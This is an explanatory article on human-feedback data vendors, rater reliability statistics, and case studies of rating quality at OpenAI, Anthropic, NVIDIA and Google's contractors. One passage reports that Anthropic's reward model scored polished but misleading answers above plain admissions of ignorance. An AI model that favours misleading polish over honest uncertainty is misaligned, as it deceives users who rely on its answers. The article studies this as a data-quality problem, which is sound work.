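# Human-feedback data companies and the quality of human evaluation of language models

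## What human-data companies sell and how a rating is judged good or bad

Human-data companies, or data vendors, sell human judgements, human-written text and test results to the developers of AI systems. Their main customers are the makers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model learns to continue text from an enormous amount of writing, and it can answer the same question in many different ways. That writing does not determine which answer a person would find correct, useful or safe, so developers pay people to decide. These people are raters, although companies and journalists also call them annotators, labelers, contractors or evaluators.

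In training, the developer uses ratings to build a reward model, a second program that learns to predict which answer a rater would prefer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher with the reward model. In evaluation, the developer uses ratings to compare the unchanged chatbot with an older version or a competitor's product. Careless ratings therefore affect the chatbot's behaviour when they are used in training, and what people believe about it when they are used in evaluation.

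### Who buys, who sells and what changes hands

The biggest buyers of human data are a few rich AI companies. Mercor, a San Francisco vendor, has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with younger laboratories such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Contrary Research, part of an investment firm, estimates that the top six Chinese laboratories also spend about $500 million a year with American vendors. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia partly to win such customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

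Scale AI, founded in 2016, is one of the oldest human-data companies. It became known for labelling images for self-driving cars and now runs a site named Outlier, where people with degrees write and judge chatbot answers. Meta, which develops its own models, owns 49% of Scale. Edwin Chen, who had worked on content moderation at Twitter, started Surge AI in 2020. Surge's raters work through a subsidiary, Data Annotation, whose website doesn't mention Surge. Mercor began in 2023 as a hiring platform and later turned to finding professionals to train and test models. Prolific started by finding participants for academic surveys and experiments, and AI developers now use its panel to get the views of ordinary people. The Amsterdam company Toloka began in 2014 with microtasks, jobs of a few seconds or minutes that almost anyone could do, and has since moved towards work done by physicists, lawyers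 and software engineers. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, uses volunteers. Visitors to its public site put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and Arena ranks the models by these votes.

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether the landlord may keep the deposit because the paint has faded. The simplest data a vendor can produce from this question is a pairwise comparison, in which a rater reads two answers and marks the better one. At Surge, according to Contrary Research, the rater also explains the choice. A score rates a single answer, say from 1 to 7. It carries more information than a comparison if all raters use the scale the same way, but they often don't. A rubric lists separate criteria for this one question, each of which the answer passes or fails. Here the criteria might be that the answer distinguishes wear from damage, asks where the tenant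 lives, and gives the deadline for returning the deposit.

Vendors also write benchmarks, fixed sets of questions on which anyone can test a model. A benchmark's answer key is the set of answers treated as correct. A vendor can use votes, rubrics or benchmark results to publish a ranking of models. In August 2026, Surge maintained eight public benchmarks, on subjects from chart reading to research mathematics, and combined them into a single index.

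Rubrics have become a large part of the business because computers can't automatically check some kinds of work. A computer can check whether software runs, so models could learn programming by trial and error, but no such check exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work in their fields consists of, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026). The article is the Chinese version of a feature from The Verge and New York Magazine, for which the reporter interviewed more than 30 workers. Some of them write rubrics, while others grade those rubrics, judge chatbot answers against a rubric, or write an ideal answer that would pass it.

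In one kind of Mercor project, teams of lawyers, bankers or consultants act out an imaginary office with its own email and calendars. They produce a hundred or more documents for, say, a mining company that is considering a move into data centres. Another team uses the documents to create tasks that a model fails, and then writes the rubrics. The industry calls simulated workplaces where a model can practise "environments", and by August 2026 Surge marketed them as its biggest product, according to Contrary Research. In these projects people apply their judgement by writing the rubric, and one person's mistake in it can affect every answer later marked by a model grader, a language model that scores answers in place of a human.

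### From cheap crowds to professionals

The work used to be general and poorly paid. On Remotasks, Scale's older platform, pay for some tasks in the Philippines fell below one cent after the platform expanded to India and Venezuela. According to Contrary Research, most of Surge's competitors, which recruit in poorer countries, pay $5 an hour. By contrast, in August 2026 Data Annotation advertised $25 to $50 an hour for general work and $75 to $150 for specialists in engineering, law, medicine and finance. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reported that some bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors earn hundreds of dollars an hour.

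The shift happened mainly because models improved. Anyone can see that an answer is rude or incoherent, but far fewer people can see that a fluent paragraph on tenancy law relies on a rule that does not apply. Vendors now recruit from almost any occupation, including chefs, private detectives and wildlife conservation scientists, and one advertisement sought an expert in the humour of North American teenagers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the vendors as labour middlemen, and the people they place as a mixture of laid-off office workers, underemployed writers, employees with a second job and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Many of them badly need the money, which is easy to overlook when a vendor presents its raters mainly by their credentials.

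In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation of October 2025. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), by its co-founder Foody, puts the company's network at more than five million experts. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million every day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is less than 1% of the network, at an average of a little over $130 each.

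Foody put Mercor's annualized revenue in June at more than $2 billion, Riley (2026) reported in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*. An annualized figure scales a short period's revenue up to a full year, and Mercor was growing fast, so earlier months brought in less. Documents that The Information saw show revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from makers of AI models. The $2 billion also includes contractors' pay, which is reportedly 60 to 70% of what Mercor bills, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. That would leave the company $600 million to $800 million.

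Surge had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024, the latest figure it has published, and Scale had $870 million that year. Handshake, a student recruiting network that entered the human-data business in 2025, reached $1 billion in annualized revenue in 2026.

Estimates of the whole market differ too widely to be of much use. Contrary Research cites one of $2.6 billion for 2026, which is less than the combined annualized revenue of Mercor and Handshake. It derives another, of $35 billion to $70 billion, from large technology companies' investment plans, using an assumption about data budgets from the head of Turing, which is itself a vendor. The latest figures for Mercor, Handshake, Surge, Turing and a smaller firm, micro1, add up to about $5 billion a year, including raters' pay. That total mixes different years and relies largely on the companies' own statements, but it is probably closer to the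 truth than either estimate.

### The path of one judgement

Suppose a developer wants to know whether the new version of its chatbot handles legal questions like the tenant's better than the old one. The developer begins by writing instructions for the raters, and many later problems start there. If the instructions only say to choose the better answer, the rater must decide whether to prefer caution to confidence or detail to brevity, and what to do when both answers are wrong. Good instructions settle such points and give examples. Raters often have nothing else to go on. 凤凰网 reports that managers on Mercor's projects speak only of "the client", and that workers may have to guess what their ratings are for.

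The vendor then finds the raters. Katya, a former content marketer who appears in that feature under a pseudonym, applied to Mercor by talking to an automated interviewer, which had a man's voice and asked specific questions about her CV. Some weeks later, Mercor offered her work on condition that she sign a contract, undergo a background check and install monitoring software. Prolific's customers instead select people from a panel by characteristics such as age and country, and Arena takes whoever visits. These methods produce different groups of raters, who may judge the same two answers differently.

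Many vendors then give applicants a qualification test. At Data Annotation, applicants do tasks like those in the job. This can screen out people who misread instructions, but a pass shows only how well someone works when a job depends on it. Preparation can be brief. For Katya's second project, an email announced an introductory video call 45 minutes after she signed the contract, on a Sunday evening. She had to assess conversations between a chatbot and its users, many of whom were apparently practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. The criteria included how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was appropriate.

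The rater sees the tenant's question with the two answers side by side. A careful developer removes the names of the versions and shuffles left and right, since some people favour whichever answer they read first. The rater reads both answers, perhaps looks up the law, picks one and writes a sentence explaining the choice. The vendor's time limit matters a great deal, because a rater can judge the tone of a legal answer in two minutes but can rarely check the law that quickly. Almost all the Mercor workers in the feature reported that demands rose while time limits and pay fell as a project went on. One retail specialist's time limit for a task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half.

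The vendor then reviews the ratings. A second rater may judge the same pair, and a senior rater may read the first rater's explanation. The vendor may also include hidden "gold items", which are tasks with a known answer, to catch people who click at random. Surge uses hidden quizzes, manual review, and software that monitors its raters' performance.

The usual way to combine three raters' judgements of the pair is a majority vote, though more elaborate algorithms give extra weight to raters with a better record. If each rater picks the better answer 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Voting cannot correct a mistake that all three share, such as a common but false belief about deposits.

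The developer receives a file with one line for each pair of answers, containing the question, both answers, the winner and perhaps the explanation. Unless the developer has asked for the individual votes, a pair on which the raters split two to one looks the same as one on which they all agreed.

### Reliability, consistency and validity

The quality of the ratings in that file depends partly on their reliability, which is the degree to which repeated or independent judgements of the same item agree. Consistency is narrower. It is the degree to which one rater, or one project, gives the same judgement of the same item at different times. A rater who prefers the short answer on Monday and the long one on Friday is inconsistent, regardless of how other raters judge the two answers. Validity is the degree to which a rating measures the quality that its seller or publisher claims it measures.

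Ratings can be reliable and consistent without being valid. Suppose two friends rate the hygiene of local restaurants by looking only at the dining rooms. They agree about nearly every restaurant and give the same marks a month later, but their ratings are not valid, because the dirt that makes diners ill is in the kitchens. A team of raters who judge legal answers by their confident tone and neat layout will also agree closely, and their agreement may well reassure the buyer even though their ratings are not valid either.

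Validity is harder to check than reliability. A vendor can measure reliability with just a second rater, but to measure validity it needs a better standard outside the ratings, such as a specialist who checks the law or a record of what happened to tenants who followed the advice. The same difficulty applies to benchmarks. According to Riley, Adarsh Hiremath, who runs Mercor with Foody, argues that high scores on public benchmarks do not guarantee that a model can handle a particular business's systems and policies. Mercor builds custom benchmarks for companies, so Hiremath has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is sound because good scores on general questions are evidence only about general questions.

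Raters can disagree without anyone having made a mistake. A rating is an error if the rater would withdraw it after learning, for example, that they had misread the question or didn't know a relevant fact. Google had workers in India label Reddit posts by emotion for its GoEmotions dataset. In 2022 Surge had people familiar with American internet culture check the labels, and they found 30% severely wrong, according to Contrary Research. The original workers had labelled a sarcastic cheer for cold McDonald's food as love and a shout of excitement as anger.

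Those two labels are errors, because what the writer meant doesn't depend on the rater's taste. The 30% figure is less certain, because it comes from a company whose business is replacing cheap raters with better-informed ones, and because it counts disagreements between two teams, some of which may have been over posts that can fairly be read either way.

Suppose two lawyers read the answers to the tenant, both of which state the law correctly. One lawyer prefers the short answer because it tells the tenant what to do, and the other prefers the long one because it covers the exceptions. Neither has missed anything, and no further fact would have to change either one's mind. This disagreement is legitimate, and a buyer who wants to know what tenants like should keep it in the data. A majority vote removes it. If 60 raters out of 100 prefer the short answer, the file lists that answer as the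 winner and doesn't record that 40 preferred the long one.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

The simplest measure of reliability is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same judgement. It flatters the raters whenever one judgement is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters each accept or reject the same 100 answers, with this result:

| | Second rater accepts | Second rater rejects | Total |
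|---|---|---|---|
| First rater accepts | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| First rater rejects | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 85 of the 100 answers, so raw agreement is 85%. But two people who accept nearly everything would agree most of the time even without reading the answers. The first rater accepts 88% of the answers and the second 87%. If both chose at random at those rates, they would both accept 0.88 × 0.87, or 76.6%, of the answers and both reject 0.12 × 0.13, or 1.6%. Chance agreement is the sum of the two, about 78%.

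Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812), or about 0.31. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so these raters are a little less than a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Their agreement is weak on rejections, since at least one rater rejected 20 of the answers but both rejected only 5 of those. Developers often collect ratings to find the bad answers, and they could not rely on this pair to do that, despite the raw agreement of 85%.

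A weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common each verdict is. If both raters had accepted about half of the answers and still agreed on 85, chance agreement would have been about 50% and kappa about 0.70. A kappa from a task in which rejections are rare is therefore hard to compare with one from an evenly balanced task, and a reader needs the raw agreement and the acceptance rates beside it. A low kappa can come from rater errors or from legitimate disagreement, and someone has to read the 15 answers that received different verdicts to find out which.

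Cohen's kappa also assumes two raters who have both judged every item, and few commercial projects are so tidy. Dozens of raters may each judge a different part of the material, and some leave after a day. Krippendorff's alpha, which takes its name from the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, copes with any number of raters and with missing judgements. It can also take account of the size of a disagreement, so that on a scale from 1 to 7 a 6 against a 7 weighs much less than a 1 against a 7, whereas the basic form of kappa counts both simply as disagreements. Its formula starts from disagreement:

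alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For the 100 answers above, alpha is about 0.32, almost the same as kappa, because the two calculations barely differ when there are two raters, a yes-or-no verdict and no missing ratings.

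## The first rating teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, and how often their raters agreed

In March 2022 OpenAI described how it had turned GPT-3, which continued text but often failed to do what its user wanted, into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that followed instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model, trained on the work of about 40 people, to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size.

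### OpenAI's forty raters

OpenAI found these raters through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI. According to Scale AI, OpenAI hired the freelancers itself, while Scale recruited specialised raters. The researchers kept the team small so they could stay in close contact with people who did the work full-time. They answered the raters' questions in a shared chat room.

OpenAI gave applicants a four-part screening test. Applicants flagged text that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political material, and ranked several answers to the same prompt. The researchers compared both sets of judgements with their own. Applicants also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7. OpenAI could not legally pick contractors by demographic group, so in the last part it asked applicants to name the topics and cultural groups for which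 they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own judgements and an average score of 6 for the written answers, but they did not apply either threshold strictly.

A test like this selects people who agree with the researchers. An employer may reasonably want that, but it makes later agreement weaker evidence that the ratings are correct, because the raters may also share the researchers' mistakes.

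In routine work, a rater saw one prompt with four to nine answers. The rater scored each answer from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it invented facts or gave harmful advice, and then ranked the whole set. Ranking saves effort because one ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI collected rankings for about 33,000 training prompts. To save money, it had only one rater judge most comparisons, so for most of the training data nobody knows whether a second rater would have agreed.

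The written instructions defined helpful, truthful and harmless answers and gave examples of each. The researchers revised the instructions during the project and changed which qualities took priority. Raters put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Suppose one answer tells a tenant exactly what to write to the landlord but gives the wrong deadline, and another is vague but correct. A rater following the instructions could choose the helpful answer for the training data and the correct one in the final evaluations.

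The raters who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. OpenAI researchers who compared summaries in an earlier project had agreed with each other about as often, 73% of the time. Two raters choosing at random between two options would agree half the time, so the training-data raters' chance-corrected agreement is about 0.45.

OpenAI hired a second group of raters from the same suppliers to check whether a model trained on the choices of 40 people might please only those 40. It gave the new raters no screening test and used none of their ratings for training. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original team did, and they agreed with one another more often than the original team, 77.3% of the time. The original team had been screened for agreement with researchers and skill with sensitive material, which need not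 make raters agree with one another. The two groups may also have judged answers of different difficulty.

In a second check, Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters they had learned from and 69.6% of the choices of the group left out. The small gap is good evidence that the models had learned more than individual quirks, though it shows little about how well they would predict the choices of people unlike these raters. Of the 19 raters who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35, and the largest nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each.

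### Anthropic's twenty prolific writers

Anthropic took a different approach for its helpful-and-harmless dataset, released a month later, and recruited raters without a data vendor. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) invited experienced American workers on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to chat with Anthropic's models. About 20 of these workers produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read samples of the workers' conversations and kept the people whose dialogues were sophisticated and varied. They guessed that people who write well and raise interesting subjects would also judge answers well, and they found writing easier to check than judgement. They hired more raters on Upwork after similarly light checks.

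At each turn, the rater saw two answers, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from it. In a separate task, called red-teaming, raters tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and picked the more harmful answer. The dataset grew to about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness.

Anthropic told its raters that "lying isn't helpful" and otherwise mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers hoped that a large and varied dataset would give as good a return on their money as a smaller, more closely checked one. They did not expect raters to verify facts, and raters often preferred answers with web links that did not work.

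The researchers compared the ratings with their own only afterwards. They agreed with the raters on roughly 63% of about 320 comparisons, a rate they called poor. They suspected that the sample was unusually hard, because their reward model also did several points worse on it than on the rest of the test data.

The ten-point gap between the two companies' figures exaggerates the difference in quality. OpenAI's figure measures how often raters agreed with each other, while Anthropic's measures how often raters agreed with researchers. OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had also hired people partly for agreeing with its researchers. Still, raters who each define "helpful" for themselves will probably agree less often than raters given pages of examples.

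The data were still useful despite the poor agreement. Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, which is possible because a reward model learns from tens of thousands of comparisons, and random errors largely cancel out. On a separate test of helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model chose correctly 86% of the time, against a human average of 75%. Its three most confident mistakes were all about honesty, and in each it scored a polished but misleading answer above a plain admission of ignorance. Bai and colleagues suggest that the human-written test answers may have been too unlike the model-written answers in the training data. If the raters shared a preference for polished answers, that would have had the same effect, and collecting more comparisons from the same people would not have fixed it.

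### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement can be converted into accuracy with a few assumptions. Suppose that every pair has one right answer, that each rater picks it with the same probability p on every pair, and that one rater's mistakes have no bearing on another's. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If two raters agree on 73% of pairs, then on these assumptions p, the chance that a rater is right, is about 0.84. Both raters are right on about 70.5% of the pairs and both are wrong on about 2.5%. A majority of three raters is right about 93% of the time, since all three are right about 59% of the time and exactly two are right about 34% of the time.

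The equation has a second solution, p = 0.16. Raters who are wrong 84% of the time would also agree with one another 73% of the time, so we need outside knowledge to establish that the raters are right more than half the time.

For Anthropic's 63% agreement, the same formula gives an accuracy of about 75% if raters and researchers were equally accurate. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, the raters were right about 66%.

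The assumption that all pairs are equally hard is rarely true. Suppose instead that raters recognise the right answer on 46% of the pairs and guess at random on the rest. They agree on all of the easy pairs and half of the hard ones, so their overall agreement is again 73%. But each rater is now right only 73% of the time, and so is a majority of three, because a majority of random guesses is still right only half the time on the hard pairs.

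Shared mistakes are worse because they look like agreement. Suppose that one pair in ten depends on a point of tenancy law that every rater gets wrong in the same way, so they all agree on those pairs. If overall agreement is 73%, they agree on 70% of the remaining pairs, which implies an accuracy of about 82% there. Voting cannot correct a mistake that every rater makes, so adding raters cannot raise overall accuracy above 90%.

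| What lies behind 73% agreement | One rater is right | A majority of three is right | A very large majority vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes, equally likely on every pair | 84% | 93% | nearly 100% |
| Certainty on 46% of pairs, guesses on the rest | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| A shared mistake on 10% of pairs, independent mistakes on the rest | 73% | 82% | 90% |

A buyer who knows only that raters agreed 73% of the time can't tell which row applies. The buyer's instructions can also lead raters to make the same mistake. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on the quality of annotated data and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They warn that raters may agree because they all misunderstood a concept or read an ambiguous instruction in the same way. Hiring more raters to follow the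 same bad instruction then adds cost without correcting the mistake.

### When the same rater judges twice

Some of the disagreement between raters arises because individual raters are inconsistent. The standard way to measure this is a test-retest check, in which a rater judges the same items again after some time. *Consistency is Key*, a study by Abercrombie and colleagues (2025), found that researchers in language processing rarely report such checks. The buyer has to pay for the same items twice, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) points out that repetition can make raters careless or tired, so a changed answer doesn't always mean that the rater was unsure.

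In their own experiments, Abercrombie and colleagues found that raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If two raters with the same tastes and knowledge each made enough random slips to contradict themselves on a quarter of two-way choices, they would also contradict each other on a quarter of those choices. That is close to the 27% disagreement in OpenAI's team, so slips alone could produce disagreement of about that size. The four tasks were not comparisons of chatbot answers, however, so this does not prove that slips explain OpenAI's figure.

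In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), the study closest to the vendors' ordinary work, people recruited through Prolific compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT questions. Ten came back after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. This figure was 73.9% when they had first called the answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". Calling the two answers equal the second time counted as a change, so not every change was a reversal.

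With only ten people, the true rate for such raters could easily be ten points higher or lower. The difference between strong and slight preferences is still plausible, and it supports Anthropic's 2022 decision to leave out every comparison in which the rater expressed the weakest available preference.

Consistency also depends on what raters look for. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), experts marked errors in AI-written descriptions of video scenes and later marked some of the same descriptions again. For Italian, the kappa between the two passes was 0.66 for English-sounding phrases but only 0.26 for wrongly described actions and 0.19 for missing names. The experts were less consistent on factual errors than on style, perhaps because an awkward phrase is visible on the page, while a rater has to notice that a name is missing. Each kappa comes from a few dozen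 marked errors at most, so the exact values matter less than the differences between them.

Raters can come to agree with each other even as their own scores change. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), raters scored how subjective each text was, and at first their scores had almost nothing in common. When two of them scored 250 texts again, their new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, where 1 would be a perfect match, but at only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier scores. The raters had apparently moved towards a common standard. A buyer who saw only the second round would think the raters had been more reliable than they were.

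Researchers can also look for inconsistency without bringing raters back to score the same items again. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares the scores that the same rater gave on very similar prompts in two public datasets, and counts a gap of at least 15 points as an inconsistency. It found many such gaps, but they are weaker evidence than different scores for a repeated item, because the answers to two similar prompts may differ in quality.

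### NVIDIA's filtered ratings

NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also develops language models, has published several sets of ratings with an unusually full account of how its vendors produced them. The first, *HelpSteer* (2023), used about 200 American raters through Scale AI. Only one rater scored each answer, and each annotation then went through at least two human reviews.

For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), NVIDIA hired about 1,000 raters through Scale and had at least three score each answer. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points on a five-point scale, two more raters scored the answer. Agreement on helpfulness was at first 0.465, measured by weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. NVIDIA and Scale then clarified the guidelines, for instance on how to judge helpfulness when the question is unclear. Scale threw out the work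 of raters whom it distrusted or who often disagreed with others, NVIDIA kept only the three closest ratings for each answer, and kappa rose to 0.706. NVIDIA then dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which even the three closest ratings were more than two points apart, and kappa reached 0.791. In total, Scale and NVIDIA discarded about half of the ratings.

The same raters had also compared pairs of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) report a kappa of 0.489 for the unfiltered comparisons. Kappa rose to 0.843 when they kept the three closest ratings for each pair and dropped pairs with a wide spread, and to 0.878 when they also dropped the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero.

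Much of this rise comes from keeping only the three closest of five ratings. If five raters chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three would pick the same answer, so the three closest votes would always agree perfectly. NVIDIA's six-point scale weakens this effect but does not remove it. If five raters give −3, −3, 1, 2 and 2, the procedure keeps the last three, records that the second answer is better, and discards the ratings of the two people who thought it much worse. The clearer guidelines may well have improved the ratings too, but the figures for *HelpSteer2* do not separate that improvement from the effect of the selection.

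NVIDIA used the same filter on a larger scale in 2025. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. The questions and answers came from *HelpSteer3*, a companion dataset of written feedback. Scale supplied the raters for general, scientific and programming questions, and a second vendor, Translated, supplied those for other languages. After filtering, kappa was 0.890 overall and above 0.85 for every type of question.

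The two groups used the scale differently, although agreement within each was high. Scale's raters most often called one answer "better", while Translated's mostly chose "slightly better" or an even split. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale may have trained its raters to give stronger verdicts, though the questions in other languages may also have been easier, leaving less difference between the answers. Buyers should be wary of comparing the strength of the two groups' preferences until both vendors have rated the same pairs.

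The models trained on the data provide better evidence for NVIDIA's methods. RewardBench tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers. The same Llama 3 model scored 88.8% after training on *HelpSteer2*, 73.9% after training on Anthropic's 2022 data, and 66.1% after training on the first *HelpSteer*. That is a large gain from only about 10,000 pairs, but it can't all be attributed to the filter, because the newer dataset also had stronger answers and more raters per item. RewardBench also treats one answer in every pair as the better one, so it can't show how a reward model behaves when people legitimately differ.

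In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), including several NVIDIA researchers, examined the *HelpSteer2* ratings before filtering. Excluding cases in which all the preferences were slight, raters preferred opposite answers in 24% of the pairs. The team read a sample of these disagreements and noted the causes, often several for one pair. Differences over length contributed to 44% of them, differences over format to 32%, and taste and unclear questions to 22% each. Errors in the answers, which some raters may have missed or taken less seriously than others, contributed to 24%.

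So dropping disputed items removes some bad ratings, but mostly it hides how hard some items are to rate. If one rater missed a false deadline in the answer to the tenant, removing that rating improves the dataset, and correcting it improves the dataset more. If the disagreement is legitimate, dropping the item loses information about tenants. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) avoids the word "disagreement" for such cases because the word implies that the two views cannot both hold.

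Reward models do not recover the disagreement between raters that aggregated data leaves out. When Zhang and colleagues trained one on combined *HelpSteer2* scores, it scored the preferred answer an average of 1.57 points higher than the other on pairs where raters agreed, and 1.22 points higher where they diverged. A chatbot trained with it would learn to favour one style almost as strongly where users are split as where they agree.

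A developer can defend leaving a pair out of the training data when its ratings average close to zero, since the reward model would have no clear winner to learn from, but leaving such pairs out of an evaluation is much harder to defend. NVIDIA set aside 352 of its filtered comparisons to check its reward models, so a score on that set covers only pairs on which at least three raters roughly agreed. A buyer can avoid this problem by asking the vendor for every individual rating and for the kappa before filtering. Zhang and colleagues released the individual *HelpSteer2* ratings, so other researchers can decide which disputes to count as mistakes.

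## Google's outside raters: spam, time limits and tasks beyond their knowledge

A filter like NVIDIA's works only if most raters have read what they are judging. In a project that Scale AI ran for Google from March 2023 to April 2024, many apparently had not. They submitted nonsense or text pasted from a chatbot, and some made good money from it. Raters at Google's other contractors wanted to judge answers properly but said they had too little time and often too little knowledge.

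### Bulba Experts

The project was called Bulba Experts, after a code name for Bard, the chatbot that Google has since renamed Gemini. Sam Blum described it in Inc. magazine in June 2025, using internal Scale documents and interviews with former workers. Landymore writes in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, a summary of Blum's report, that experts in the relevant fields were meant to do the work, which often required an advanced degree. A former contributor told Inc. that many of the people Scale took on did not have one. A former queue manager, who reviewed and approved contributors' work, said that clients asked for certain qualifications but nobody checked whether the workers had them.

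The internal documents describe the resulting spam as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". A reviewer can spot gibberish at a glance, but incorrect information is much harder to catch because the reviewer also has to know the subject. Reasoning copied from a chatbot may read well and even be right, but Google was paying for human experts' reasoning.

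Scale's efforts to stop the spam were fairly crude. Scale advised supervisors to run entries through ZeroGPT, a program that estimates whether a chatbot wrote a text. Memos and guidelines called for refusing or removing contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. But some of the people Scale removed came back by using a VPN, which hides a user's location. Country bans therefore do little to stop spammers who use VPNs, and they also exclude honest experts who live in those countries.

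There were also too few reviewers. The queue manager recalled that the team that assigned workers once "dumped 800 spammers" on the project, and they spammed every task. Former contractors said many spammers were paid because it had become almost impossible to catch them all.

Scale spokesperson Joe Osborne told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers".

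The documents show that supervisors knew about the spam and were fighting it, but not how much of it reached Google. That depends on what share of the submissions was spam and what share of the spam Scale caught, and neither figure is public. If 30% of submissions were spam and Scale caught 80% of it, about 8% of the work it delivered was spam. If Scale caught 98%, the figure was below 1%. Scale's reply is consistent with either. The payments to spammers don't show how much spam got through, because Scale could have paid for a submission and still held it back. Inc. only asked whether unqualified workers had muddied Google's data, in a passage that ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) quotes.

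Scale also banned some workers by mistake, and a vendor that bans people hastily loses some honest raters along with the spammers. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* recounts that Business Insider found 85 of Scale's working documents open to anyone with the link. Some were spreadsheets that sorted workers into high quality, low quality and cheating, and some listed the people banned by mistake.

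### Three minutes for an answer

Google was meanwhile paying other contractors to judge Bard's answers. Alba (2023), in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, spoke to contract workers at firms including Appen, an Australian data vendor, and Accenture, a consultancy. Some earned as little as $14 an hour. Their documents showed convoluted instructions and deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. The answers covered subjects ranging from medication doses to state laws, in which the workers had no special expertise.

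Three minutes is very little time for this kind of task. Most adults read about 240 words a minute, so reading two 200-word answers takes about 100 seconds. That leaves the rater about 80 seconds to look up the dose, apply the guidelines and choose.

The guidelines told raters to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search, and did not require them to check facts rigorously when judging helpfulness. In one example, an answer about Michael Jackson gave the wrong year for the film *Moonwalker*. The guidelines treated the error as minor, which is reasonable for a film date. But another example concerned the right dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Raters have to find an error before they can judge whether it is minor, and a quick search may well miss a wrong dose.

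Google replied that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone, presentation or other qualities instead. It also said that the ratings did not directly affect its models' output and that it had many other ways of improving accuracy. The first point is partly fair, since three minutes is enough to judge tone. But accuracy was at least part of the job, because the same guidelines told raters to make sure that answers did not contain inaccurate or misleading information.

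Ed Stackhouse, a rater at Appen, told Alba that an automated system flagged people who took too long. Google disputed this and said Appen was responsible for performance reviews. Appen did not respond, and Accenture said it does not comment on work for clients. In a letter to Congress in May 2023, Stackhouse had warned that the speed of the work could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". He knew the work well, but he had no measurements of Bard to support this prediction.

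The raters could communicate with Google only through a comments box on each task. They did not know where the answers came from or what happened to their ratings. OpenAI's 40 raters, by contrast, could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Without a chat room to clear up an ambiguous instruction early, thousands of raters may each interpret it in their own way.

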